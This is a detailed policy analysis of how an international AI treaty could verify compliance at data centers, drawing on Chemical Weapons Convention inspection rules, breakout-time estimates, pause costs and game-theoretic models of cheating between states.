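Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a verification system that doesn't depend on a government's willingness to accuse another. They think states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. Their monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, semiconductor exports and cloud computing, along with readings that operators volunteer. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger an inspection. They leave open how to calibrate the trigger.

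Whether the idea works would depend on calibration. In the earlier example of 200 sites tested weekly, a false alarm rate of 1 percent produced about 104 false alarms a year. If half the sites were in one country, that country could expect 52 of them and would use up the MIRI draft's limit of 20 inspections by late May. A violator there could wait for the limit to run out and then cheat until January. Adding the second, different check from the same example would reduce the total across all 200 sites to about seven inspections a year, which an inspectorate could handle. Two of those would concern real violations.

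Such accuracy would be difficult to achieve with the proposed data sources. Grid data, like readings from a building's power meter, reveal little about what the computers are doing. They would be useful mainly for finding undeclared sites, which have no treaty chips or meters to raise an alarm.

Automatic triggers would also help saboteurs. Under rules like the chemical treaty's, a state that wanted inspectors inside a rival's data center would have to request the inspection in its own name and give reasons. With an automatic trigger, it could cause an inspection by disturbing some enclosures, without being named in the record. If saboteurs staged 0.9 convincing alarms a year, as in the earlier example, they would cause roughly one inspection in nine. A host could also provoke alarms at its own sites, to use up the yearly limit or to make other governments tired of inspections that find nothing.

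Two changes would make the proposal safer. The trigger could require anomalies in two measurements that don't share a cause, such as the chips' reports and the network records, so that a saboteur couldn't set it off just by silencing some chips. The first automatic step could also be a focused investigation, with an inspection following only if the host didn't resolve the anomaly by a fixed deadline.

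The council could keep the power to stop an inspection through "reverse consensus", a rule the World Trade Organization uses to set up panels on trade disputes. An inspection would go ahead unless every council member voted to stop it. On a council of two, the suspect couldn't block an inspection alone, and the other power could let it go ahead without accusing anyone. The political fight would then be over the trigger's settings, which the parties would have to agree on before they knew whom it would affect.

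### Stopping abusive requests

A state might request an inspection to look at a rival's hardware, interrupt its work or embarrass it. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this at three points. A request has to name the site and give the information behind the concern. The council can then block it by the three-quarters vote. After the inspection, the council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to request one. If it did, the council considers making that state pay some of the costs.

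A bill would do little to deter a government that hoped to learn how a rival builds its AI systems. The test-ban treaty (CTBTO, 2023) goes further in a separate section on frivolous or abusive requests, which allows its council to suspend a state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. The MIRI draft's articles on inspections and disputes set no penalty for abuse. The draft relies instead on its consensus rule, its yearly limit and a requirement for credible information, and it would need a penalty if it dropped the consensus rule.

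The council should judge a request by the evidence available when the state made it. If only a quarter of alarms are real, three out of four honest requests will lead to inspections that find no violation. Punishing states for those requests would discourage others that the treaty depends on.

A yearly limit on inspections protects hosts from harassment, but under majority voting, a violator's allies could use up the limit by requesting inspections of harmless sites. The parties could prevent this by giving each requesting state its own allowance and reserving a few inspections for alarms that the secretariat has confirmed.

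A host can also use its right to approve inspectors as a veto. Both MIRI-style drafts require the inspected and requesting states to approve the team, so a host could delay the visit indefinitely by rejecting every candidate. Under the chemical treaty, the head of the secretariat chooses the team. The host can refuse only the observer whom the requesting state may send, and the inspectors record any such refusal in their report. The AI drafts already provide for lists of approved inspectors, so the simplest fix would be to make those lists binding. A state could remove a name before an inspection was called, but after that it would have to admit anyone still on the list.

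## Inspecting a data center under managed access

Once a challenge inspection goes ahead, the two sides have to settle what the inspectors may see. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives detailed procedures for this, and Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on it. Their draft has few rules for what happens inside the site beyond requiring inspectors to protect sensitive information and pass on only what is pertinent. Most AI treaties would need fuller rules, since seven of the eight sets of proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include on-site inspectors.

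### How the chemical rules work

The requesting state first draws a perimeter at least 10 metres outside any building. The host can accept it or, within 24 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, propose a larger one that encloses it. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's perimeter is used. Either way, the host must grant access inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. The deadlines are much shorter for declared sites. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and, at most kinds of declared site, enter after a briefing of no more than three hours.

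Someone could drive evidence off the site during these talks, so the host must start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country. The inspectors take over the recording when they reach the perimeter. They may search departing vehicles, but not private cars or people.

Inside, the host must allow "the greatest degree of access" but may protect national security and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed substances, or admit only individual inspectors to certain areas. It may also ask for random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms rather than inspect them all.

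Whenever the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the withheld item is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

### What practice inspections showed

Several countries have rehearsed these rules at military and industrial sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports lessons that John Walker of the British Foreign Office drew from trials at government facilities. Walker concluded that a host can provide some access to even the most sensitive building, but that careful preparation is essential. Inspectors also became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful.

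Other trials exposed weaknesses. At a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a shift change, and the inspectors could check only the large trucks and tankers. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about 75 percent of what they heard. In one British trial, the person playing the requesting state's observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The host confined the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse the host of concealing essential information.

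Participants in Tucker's workshop also worked through a fictional inspection in which the host let inspectors see five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If one room held the prohibited work, the inspectors would miss it two times out of three. The participants thought random selection worked best for spaces that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as storage bunkers. Long rows of identical AI servers fit that description well.

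Workshop participants were also wary of hiding too much of a measurement. Chemical inspectors use software that can reduce an analysis to a yes or no, but then the chemist can't tell an exact match from a partial one, or even whether the machine is working. Inspectors who receive only yes-or-no answers from a chip's log would have the same problem, so they should first test the device that reads the log on logs with known contents.

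*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes trial inspections of data centers, limited to the largest clusters. Trials would help because the full combination of methods is untested. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice inspections with attestation, destructive testing and continuous monitoring. The framework's developers consider that level not yet feasible.

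### Why the host can't simply log off

The host of a chemical plant inspection can usually log off the plant's computers without hiding much, because inspectors rarely come to see them, but in a data center the computers are the object of the inspection. Switching off an accelerator erases its main memory, and an operator can make encrypted drives unreadable in seconds by deleting the key. An operator could also send a one-terabyte model out of the building in 80 seconds over a single 100-gigabit-per-second link, or carry it out on a pocket-sized drive. The chemical treaty's exit rules would not prevent either, though the MIRI draft at least lets officials search people as well as vehicles.

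The Chemical Weapons Convention's deadlines are also too long. In 108 hours, the example site could complete 15 runs of 10^24 FLOP each. Even the MIRI draft's 24 hours would allow three.

An AI treaty would therefore have to change the rule on computers. The host could blank a screen, but it could not log off, restart or wipe the machine behind it. This ban would have to start when the host receives notice, because waiting until the inspectors arrive would leave the host hours to delete data. The guarantee processors and network taps could record any breach at a declared site, but an undeclared site would have neither.

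| Chemical measure | Data center equivalent | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter around buildings | Perimeter that also covers power and network connections | One cluster may extend across several buildings |
| Monitoring of vehicle exits | Monitoring of vehicles, people and data links | A whole model fits on a small drive |
| Removing papers | Removing papers and clearing whiteboards | Repair logs and rack maps have to stay |
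| Covering equipment | Covering servers but not their labels, seals and cable ends | A cover can hide an extra device |
| Logging off computers | Blanking screens and leaving the machines as they are | Evidence can disappear in seconds |
| Limiting chemical analysis | Yes-or-no answers from chip logs | A broken device may look like a working one |
| Random selective access | Random choice of servers | The host could move work before the draw |

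### An inspection of the example site

Suppose 1,000 chips at the example site have signed reports showing noncompliance. They sit in 125 of the site's 12,500 servers, and the host blames a firmware error. The next table applies the chemical treaty's principle that a host may hide unrelated secrets but must then provide another kind of proof.

| Step | What the host may hide | What it then owes |
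|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Customers' names; rooms without computers | A floor plan and a look from the doorway |
| Sealing network exits | The content of the traffic | Hashes of everything that crosses the open links |
| Freezing power states | The content of the chips' memory | An encrypted copy that neither side can open alone |
| Counting chips | The inside of a server | Signed replies from its chips and a reading of its power use |
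| Choosing servers | A few racks, named before the draw | Seals, power records and signed reports for those racks |
| Checking seals and cabling | The full network plan | The route of any cable the inspectors pick |
| Pulling flagged devices | Models and data | Stored hashes that can later confirm what the devices held |
| Interviewing staff | Designs and unrelated projects | Work records for the hours in question |
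| Agreeing the record | Unrelated notes and photographs | A sealed copy at the site, in case of a dispute |

On arrival, the host checks the inspectors against the approved list, and the inspectors check the host's staff. Avellar and Grunewald recommend asking in advance for the names and credentials of the company's representatives. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors say one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. The host should also send its rack map and inventory beforehand so inspectors can compare them with the chip register.

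**Sealing network exits.** Inspectors walk around the building and match every cable entering it to a declared list. They also have to search for radio links and buried fibre that the host left off the list. The host disconnects the links it doesn't need and routes the rest through taps like those that Cankaya and colleagues designed. For the physical exits, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a data center's existing fences and cameras are probably sufficient if both sides can monitor them.

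**Freezing power states.** The flagged chips stay powered but paused, and chips that were off stay off. The remaining chips can continue their current jobs. Nobody restarts or unplugs a machine unless an inspector is present. The host may have to break this rule in a fire or a cooling failure, so both sides need a log of every exception and its reason.

**Counting and matching chips.** Inspectors send each registered chip a random number to sign. They have to seal the network first so that a chip in another city can't answer through the host's connection. A correct reply shows that the chip is probably in the building, but not which rack it is in. To check that, inspectors can disconnect a few servers and confirm that the expected eight chips stop answering. They also need to walk the aisles to look for unregistered chips, which won't answer.

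Inspectors who rely on appearances alone can be misled. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case claim that the defendants used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the boxes of replica servers, which were then taken for real ones in a U.S. Commerce Department audit (Fortune, 2026). One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that another, Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges. Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors confirm that equipment works and check its labels for tampering.

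**Choosing servers at random.** Inspectors should choose individual servers at random, even though opening whole racks is more convenient, because violations may be concentrated in a few racks. Suppose the host has altered 125 servers that fill 16 racks of eight. If inspectors check 300 servers chosen at random across the site, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered server. If they check 38 complete racks, which contain about as many servers, the chance is only 33 percent. Before the draw, the host also has to name any racks it wants to exclude. If it could withdraw 16 racks afterwards, it could hide the entire violation.

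Inspectors compare seal numbers with the custody record and trace a sample of cables from end to end. The MIRI draft lets the technical body restrict the speed of connections between chips to hinder large-scale training, so an undeclared fast cable between two groups of servers would be a significant finding even if inspectors could not tell what data it had carried.

**Pulling flagged devices.** The two sides move the 125 flagged servers to a jointly guarded on-site room, where specialists can examine them later. The host shouldn't have to let the servers leave the site. The MIRI draft bars inspectors who oversee approved training runs from removing data or storage devices from a facility, but doesn't specify whether this applies to challenge inspections.

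**Interviewing staff.** Inspectors could ask technicians separately who repaired the flagged servers and when, then compare their answers with the repair logs. Tucker notes that people may say more in informal conversation than in a formal interview. In the workshop's fictional case, the host sent all its workers home, supposedly to give inspectors more freedom. To prevent this, an AI treaty should require the people who worked on the flagged servers to be available for interviews. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie.

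Each day, both sides sign a list of what the inspectors saw, what the host refused and what it offered instead. If they disagree, the list includes both versions. Chemical weapons inspectors must finish a preliminary report within 72 hours and a draft final report within 20 days. The host can comment on the report but can't force changes. The chemical weapons inspectorate excluded digital cameras from its equipment because digital images are easy to manipulate. At a data center, both sides could guard against this by signing a hash of each photograph as soon as it's taken.

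This work requires a large team. Counting the 12,500 servers at one minute each would take 208 person-hours, and having pairs of inspectors spend 15 minutes on each of the 300 sampled servers would add 150. A chemical challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it, and the workshop expected each inspector to spend eight hours a day on active inspection. That gives each inspector 28 hours, so the count and the sample alone would occupy 13 people. Most trials used teams of about ten, while the workshop's fictional team had 30.

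### Military and intelligence sites

Article VII(5) of the MIRI draft directs the technical body to adapt its methods to how sensitive a site is and how likely it is to be used for AI. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits. Scher and colleagues think this flexibility would make the agreement more acceptable to militaries and intelligence agencies, some of which may not want any monitoring. They also warn that states may see different rules for different sites as unfair.

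The arrangement is reasonable for routine monitoring but weak in a dispute. If an automated report is in doubt, more automated reports may not settle the matter. Inspectors would also have the least physical access at the sites where a government could most easily hide something, and a state planning to cheat would have good reason to classify the data center it meant to use as sensitive. The draft doesn't say whether Article VII(5) limits challenge inspections, and its article on those inspections makes no exception for military sites.

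The chemical treaty has no such exception either. A host may protect national security, but it can't use that right to conceal a violation. At a military data center, the host could move the flagged servers to a room outside the secure area, keeping them powered if their memory mattered, so inspectors wouldn't enter the main hall. If the servers couldn't be moved, a single inspector acceptable to both sides could go in under escort.

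Until then, sensors could monitor the servers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a nuclear safeguards system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around protected items. A host that wanted to fake the scene would have to spoof both.

The parties could also limit how much computing power each state may classify as sensitive. At the example site's speed, 100 chips would need more than nine months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the council could tolerate more doubt about 100 chips than about 10,000. Slow connections between the chips would make prohibited training even harder, without anyone having to look at the military's work.

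### Customers with no part in the dispute

A commercial data center may also serve hospitals, banks and foreign governments. If their work was running on the flagged servers, the host could restart it elsewhere from stored data while the original memory stayed frozen. The encrypted copy of that memory might still contain customers' records, so the parties would need to agree which parts concerned the alleged violation before anyone opened it. They could adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

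Domestic law may delay an inspection. The chemical treaty takes account of a host's constitutional limits on searches. Tucker explains that U.S. authorities need a separate warrant for each owner who refuses access. Customers of a data center own data rather than buildings, but thousands of them might object to an inspection that exposed their data. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring cloud contracts to permit treaty inspections under stated privacy rules.

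### Inspectors as an intelligence risk

The inspectors' own devices could record stray radio signals from the servers, copy data or plant malware. Under the chemical treaty, the host may examine every piece of equipment on arrival, and Tucker's workshop expected that this could take four to six hours. Even this examination can't prove the equipment harmless, so inspectors should bring as few electronics as possible. Any device that has been connected to the host's systems should stay at the site under joint seal.

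An experienced engineer on the inspection team could also learn a lot about how a rival builds large clusters from seeing its cabling, cooling and rack layout. The chemical treaty excludes citizens of both the requesting and the inspected state from the team. The MIRI draft requires only that both states approve the inspectors.

The MIRI draft also has conflicting rules on sharing what inspectors learn. Inspectors must pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, including inspection results, unfiltered. If an inspector at a Chinese data center put an unrelated secret in a report to the technical body, the U.S. government would receive it. The host and the inspectors therefore have to remove such secrets before the report leaves the site.

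### Work that has moved elsewhere

An inspection reveals most about the chips still in the building. A violator may have finished the prohibited run, sent the model abroad and returned the servers to ordinary work weeks before inspectors arrive. Network hashes recorded at the time could show that a large amount of data left, but wouldn't by themselves reveal what it was. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on monitored chips can't rule out training in secret data centers. Similarly, nuclear inspectors' focus on known facilities in Iraq contributed to their failure to detect a secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

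A clean inspection should reassure the council less the more easily the host could have removed the evidence. Suppose an alarm has a 25 percent chance of being real, and inspectors find nothing suspicious at 95 percent of innocent sites. If a violator could clean up in time in 60 percent of cases, a clean inspection would lower the chance of a violation only to 17 percent. If an immediate freeze cut that 60 percent to 10 percent, a clean inspection would lower the chance of a violation to about 3 percent.

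## Investigating faster than a violator can finish

Even a thorough inspection comes too late if the violator has already finished, so the parties have to compare how long a violation takes with how long they need to detect, investigate and stop it.

### How long a violation takes

Breakout time is the time a violator needs from starting a prohibited activity to gaining its result. For a training run, the computing alone takes:

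breakout time = total operations / (number of chips × sustained speed of each chip)

For the example site's 100,000 chips, the formula gives about seven hours for a run of 10^24 operations and 29 days for one of 10^26. With 10,000 chips, the smaller run would take about three days and the larger about nine and a half months. The formula leaves out the time needed to prepare data, write code and fix failures, but a violator can do much of that work beforehand on a few chips.

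These times could be shorter. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days if they used 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. That is about 2.5 times the speed per chip assumed for the example site. At that speed, the site would reach 10^24 operations in under three hours. Newer chips would be faster still.

Better algorithms make a model trained with a fixed number of operations more capable, though a site still takes just as long to perform those operations. If researchers halve the computing needed for a dangerous ability, they also halve the breakout time to that ability. A violator can also save time by starting from an existing model. If training a lawful model already used 90 percent of the operations in a 10^26-operation run, the example site could do the rest in about three days.

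The formula doesn't apply when the violation is running a model, for example to carry out a cyberattack or prohibited AI research. There is no total amount of computation to reach, and the violator may benefit from the first hour. Scher and colleagues consider such use much harder to verify than training. In 2025 they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence, but models have improved greatly since.

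A treaty can also lengthen breakout times. The MIRI draft lets the executive council cap yearly chip production and lets the technical body limit how fast chips run. At a tenth of its normal speed, the example site would need almost three days to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips, which would force a violator to build a conspicuous chip industry first, but they weren't convinced the gain would justify the cost.

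### How long inspections take

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed timetable. The table adds up the deadlines in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, assuming that inspectors arrive as soon as the rules allow and that the host uses all the time it has. The second column applies to most kinds of declared site.

| Event | Undeclared site (hours after notice) | Declared site (hours after notice) |
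|---|---|---|
| Inspectors arrive in the country | 12 | 12 |
| Host starts recording departing vehicles | 24 | 24 |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 48 | 36 |
| Inspectors get inside | 120 | 39 |
| Inspection ends | 204 | 123 |
| Final report is due | 924 | 843 |

An inspection of an undeclared site can therefore end eight and a half days after notice, and the final report can arrive 30 days later.

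The MIRI draft allows five days for clarification and one for access, but sets no deadline for the council's decision or the inspection. If the council took a day to decide and the inspection lasted as long as a chemical weapons inspection, the whole procedure would take ten and a half days.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers allowed up to 24 days to resolve a dispute over IAEA access to a suspicious undeclared site. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on how to resolve the agency's concerns, a joint commission then had seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran had three days to carry it out. Defenders of the deal argued that Iran could not remove all traces of nuclear material in that time. A data center operator could send a model abroad in minutes, so the same delay would be much more harmful under an AI treaty.

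The IAEA also sets timeliness goals for detecting the diversion of nuclear material. The traditional goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The agency based them on how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. It estimated that this would take only seven to ten days for plutonium already in metal form, so even the one-month goal could be too slow.

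The next table compares how long these procedures take with the length of four training runs. A violation counts as caught in time if inspectors get inside, or meet the detection goal, before the run ends.

| Procedure and time allowed | 10^24 on 100,000 chips (7 hours) | 10^24 on 10,000 chips (3 days) | 10^26 on 100,000 chips (29 days) | 10^26 on 10,000 chips (9.5 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
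| Chemical treaty, declared site: 1.6 days | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical treaty, undeclared site: 5 days | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI draft: 6 days plus the council's decision | No | No | If the council decides within three weeks | If the council decides within nine months |
| Iran deal: 24 days | No | No | Yes, with five days to spare | Yes |
| IAEA's shortest goal: one month | No | No | No, by about a day | Yes |

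These answers are optimistic because they assume the procedure starts when the run does. If the secretariat took a week to detect the 29-day run, the Iran procedure would also be too slow.

Faster detection helps only up to a point. Baker and colleagues estimate that making most checks several times faster would multiply their cost by about the same factor. They add that saving a few hours may not be a priority if clarification and political deliberation take days. An AI treaty could instead follow the IAEA's approach and set each site's deadline according to its breakout time. A site with 1,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. An ordinary inspection might be fast enough there, but only an immediate response would be fast enough at the example site.

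### Crossing the limit and gaining an advantage

A state can break the treaty in seven hours without gaining much. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations by 2025. The MIRI draft's limit is deliberately cautious. One run just above it might not change the balance of power, and a secret program that did change it could take months.

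Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the time that rivals have to respond to such a program. Two countries agree to pause AI development, with one of them six months ahead. If the follower secretly continues, the leader has to detect this and restart its own work before the follower catches up:

detection delay + response delay < catch-up time

At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months. This is longer than the six-month gap because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains less from them as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a later violator catches up faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and to 5.7 months after two. A ten-month procedure would therefore finish in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

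In Gan's main example, the agreement stays viable for nearly 19 months, meaning that both countries would still find it worthwhile to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each month of delay in responding shortens this by about four months, to about 15 months for a one-month delay and about 11 for a two-month delay. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the viable period to almost 32 months.

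Investigators have less time when the rivals are more evenly matched. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would accept in the main example.

On this timescale, an inspection that ends after eight and a half days is fast. But Gan chose illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs, and took the six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time from another scenario. Gan also assumes losing the lead is decisive in itself. In the same simulation, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. The follower would gain a decisive advantage only if it could use its temporary lead.

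The parties therefore have to decide what they are trying to prevent. If one run of 10^24 operations could be disastrous, no inspection would be fast enough at a large site. If the danger comes from months of secret work, inspectors can be careful and the parties can still respond in time.

### Stopping the clock

A precautionary pause gives inspectors more time. The operator switches off suspect computing capacity during the inquiry. Baker and colleagues describe this as an emergency measure that would show no violation was continuing on declared clusters, at a potentially high economic cost. A pause wouldn't stop work at a secret site.

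The pause has to begin within hours, before any council could meet. The MIRI draft already gives the technical body this power, because it requires operators to switch off hardware when assurance is lacking. A treaty could let the technical body's duty officer order a pause that expires after 24 hours unless a senior official renews it. Even with a prompt order, if detection took three hours and the shutdown another hour, the example site would already have completed 58 percent of a 10^24 run. The treaty should count that work toward the limit, or a violator could finish the run in pieces.

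The most certain method is a full shutdown, which disconnects the building from its main and backup power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes this as relatively straightforward if the AI systems are confined to data centers. A shutdown also works when the violation consists of running a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw, what they know about its generators and perhaps thermal images.

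But a full shutdown also stops any ordinary computing in the building, which is one reason to house AI chips separately. If it came without warning, the host would also lose its unsaved work, and the inspectors would lose the evidence in the chips' memory.

**Partial shutdown.** The operator could instead unplug only the suspect servers, while inspectors confirm this in person or with cameras. This works well if the inspectors trust the reports from the rest of the site. If they don't, the chips left running must be too few to finish a violation during the inquiry. In the chemical treaty's 204 hours, about 3,400 chips could perform 10^24 operations, so nearly 97 percent of the example site would have to be off. For a limit of 10^26, all 100,000 chips could stay on, because they would need 29 days to reach it.

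The guarantee processors could freeze every job and save an encrypted copy of the chips' memory, so that the operator can later resume from the same point. Training jobs already save their progress regularly because hardware fails so often. A freeze would preserve the evidence, and an innocent host would lose some time but little work. Copies from 100,000 H100s would take up about eight petabytes, so the site would need the storage in advance.

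A frozen chip that still has power could secretly resume work, especially if someone has compromised its guarantee processor. The operator should therefore cut the power once the copies are complete, except to flagged chips whose copies the inspectors don't trust. Those should stay on under observation.

The operator could slow any training by removing the fast cables between servers, while keeping enough capacity to serve customers. Scher and colleagues note that with 2025 algorithms, training required much faster connections than running a model did. An isolated eight-chip server would need years to reach 10^24 operations. Inspectors could check that the cables were gone without seeing any of the work on the servers.

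This is probably the best first response to suspected training, because hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models. However, it would interrupt permitted training and might slow models too large for one server. It would also do little against a violation that consists of running a model. A violator with better methods for training over slow connections might get around it, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on such methods.

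### What a day's pause costs

Rental prices give a rough idea of what a pause would cost. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). By late November the newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). The table uses $2.74 for the H100 and $9.52 for the B200.

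| Length of pause | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 B200s | 1,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $6.6 million | $23 million | $0.23 million |
| 8.5 days (chemical inspection) | $56 million | $194 million | $1.9 million |
| 24 days (Iran procedure) | $158 million | $548 million | $5.5 million |

The host would save some electricity, so its own loss would be slightly smaller. Customers who couldn't find other chips might lose much more than the rent.

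Pausing a whole site for every alarm would be expensive. The earlier example had 20 false alarms and 1.8 real ones a year. If every alarm led to an 8.5-day shutdown of 100,000 B200s, the total would be about $4.2 billion a year, or $2.4 billion for each real violation. If quick remote checks cleared 19 of the 20 false alarms within four hours, the total would fall to about $620 million. Where it was safe to pause only 1,000 flagged chips, the cost would fall by another 99 percent.

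### Compensation and provoked pauses

An innocent host has a good claim to compensation, and the parties could afford to pay it. Two hundred sites with 100,000 chips each would hold 20 million, close to the worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips reported in *How to Catch a GPU*. With the quick checks just described, false alarms would cost hosts about $270 million a year, which an annual levy of about $13 a chip would cover. Even if every false alarm led to a full 8.5-day shutdown, the levy would be $194 a chip, less than 0.25% of a B200's yearly rent.

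The fund should pay only for chips that were earning money before the alarm. Otherwise, an operator with idle chips could profit by triggering an alarm. The fund should also withhold payment until the inquiry ends, and pay nothing for delays the host caused by refusing access or losing records. This would give an innocent host a reason to cooperate quickly.

If a rival provoked five full 8.5-day pauses at a site in a year, the host would lose the use of its chips there for almost 12 percent of that year. The rival might need only to disturb some enclosures, and it would gain even if the host received full compensation, because money can't make up for lost time in a race.

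One remedy is a reciprocity rule, which would require a state requesting a pause to switch off an equal amount of its own capacity, so that it would gain no advantage from a false accusation. But the rule would also discourage honest requests, and many smaller states have too few chips to match the capacity they want paused. A third state could also exploit the rule by staging an alarm that idled both major powers.

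The secretariat would do better to make provoked pauses less rewarding. It could use the mildest pause that stops the suspected violation and let the host move permitted work to other monitored chips. It could also require stronger evidence to renew a pause than to start one. A host could use up a fixed yearly limit on pauses by staging alarms, just as it could with a limit on inspections.

### When cheating is worthwhile

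Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when an agreement based on FlexHEG hardware would be stable. Two powers each choose whether to comply or to cheat secretly. Once one discovers that the other has cheated, the agreement collapses and both race to develop AI. Continued cooperation has a value of 1, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. Neither side gains by cheating first if:

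value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first defector wins < 1

Aarne and Petrie give the example of a state that values winning at 1.5 and expects a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in an unrestricted race. They based the 10 percent partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Multiplying 1.5 by the 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so cheating is worthwhile only if the first defector's chance of winning exceeds 1/1.35, or about 0.74.

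Investigation time affects the last term. If rivals respond at once, Aarne and Petrie expect a first defector's chance of winning to be close to 0.5, but a long head start would raise it. They don't say by how much. If the chance rose steadily from 0.5 with no head start to 1 with a 12-month head start, it would reach 0.74 at a little under six months. Detection, investigation and response together would have to take less time than that.

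The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls to 0.56, and the permitted head start shrinks to about 40 days. Under the chemical treaty's timetable, the final report could take 38.5 days from notice, which would leave almost no time for detection or a response. A precautionary pause would stop the head start at declared sites from growing, so the inquiry could take longer without making cheating more attractive.

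Too many pauses over false alarms would also make cooperation less valuable. If the pauses and the resentment they caused lowered the value of cooperation from 1 to 0.9, the limit would fall from 0.74 to 0.67, and the permitted head start from nearly six months to four. The direct costs estimated above are far too small to cause that drop alone, but repeated pauses that one side considered sabotage might.

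Several of the model's assumptions affect how stable the agreement looks. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.61, because a state that cheats and fails ends up less badly off. The model also leaves out punishments other than the race itself, such as sanctions, which would make cheating less attractive.

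The value of winning is even less certain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a game in which the costs of winning can outweigh the benefits. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state facing costs that high would have no reason to cheat, however long an investigation took. The two sides may also start from unequal positions. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would stay in the agreement only if it valued winning at less than 1.39 or put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent.

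The two models differ on the effect of extreme danger. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a higher chance of catastrophe always makes the agreement more stable. If winning is worth 1.5, a chance of catastrophe above one third removes any reason to cheat, even for a state sure to win a race that doesn't end in catastrophe. But they assume that the other side will always respond by racing, whereas in Gan's model it chooses whether to race. When a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than join it, so its threat to restart isn't credible. A cheater that knows this has little to fear from detection, however fast. The parties would then need a response that they would be willing to carry out.

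## Reaching a finding when the parties dispute it

After the inspectors report, someone has to decide what their evidence proves. A state that could lose a data center over that decision will contest every weak point, so the treaty has to specify beforehand who decides and how sure they must be.

### What happened, who did it and whether it breaks the treaty

Suppose inspectors conclude that chips at the example site performed 2 × 10^24 operations on one training run. This finding of fact doesn't establish whether the government, a company or an intruder ran the job. It also doesn't establish whether the run broke the treaty, which depends on the wording of the limit, any exemption the council had granted and how far a state is responsible for companies on its territory.

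| Question | Who should answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The technical secretariat | Logs, measurements, re-run work, examined chips |
| Who is responsible? | A separate team of investigators | Access records, orders, interviews, intelligence leads |
| Does it breach the treaty? | The executive council | Both reports and the treaty text |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, divided the work in this way in Syria. After its fact-finding mission had confirmed an attack, an Investigation and Identification Team looked for those responsible. In the team's first report, the OPCW (2020) explained that the team could establish only facts, while the organisation's political bodies would judge whether Syria had complied and courts would judge individuals.

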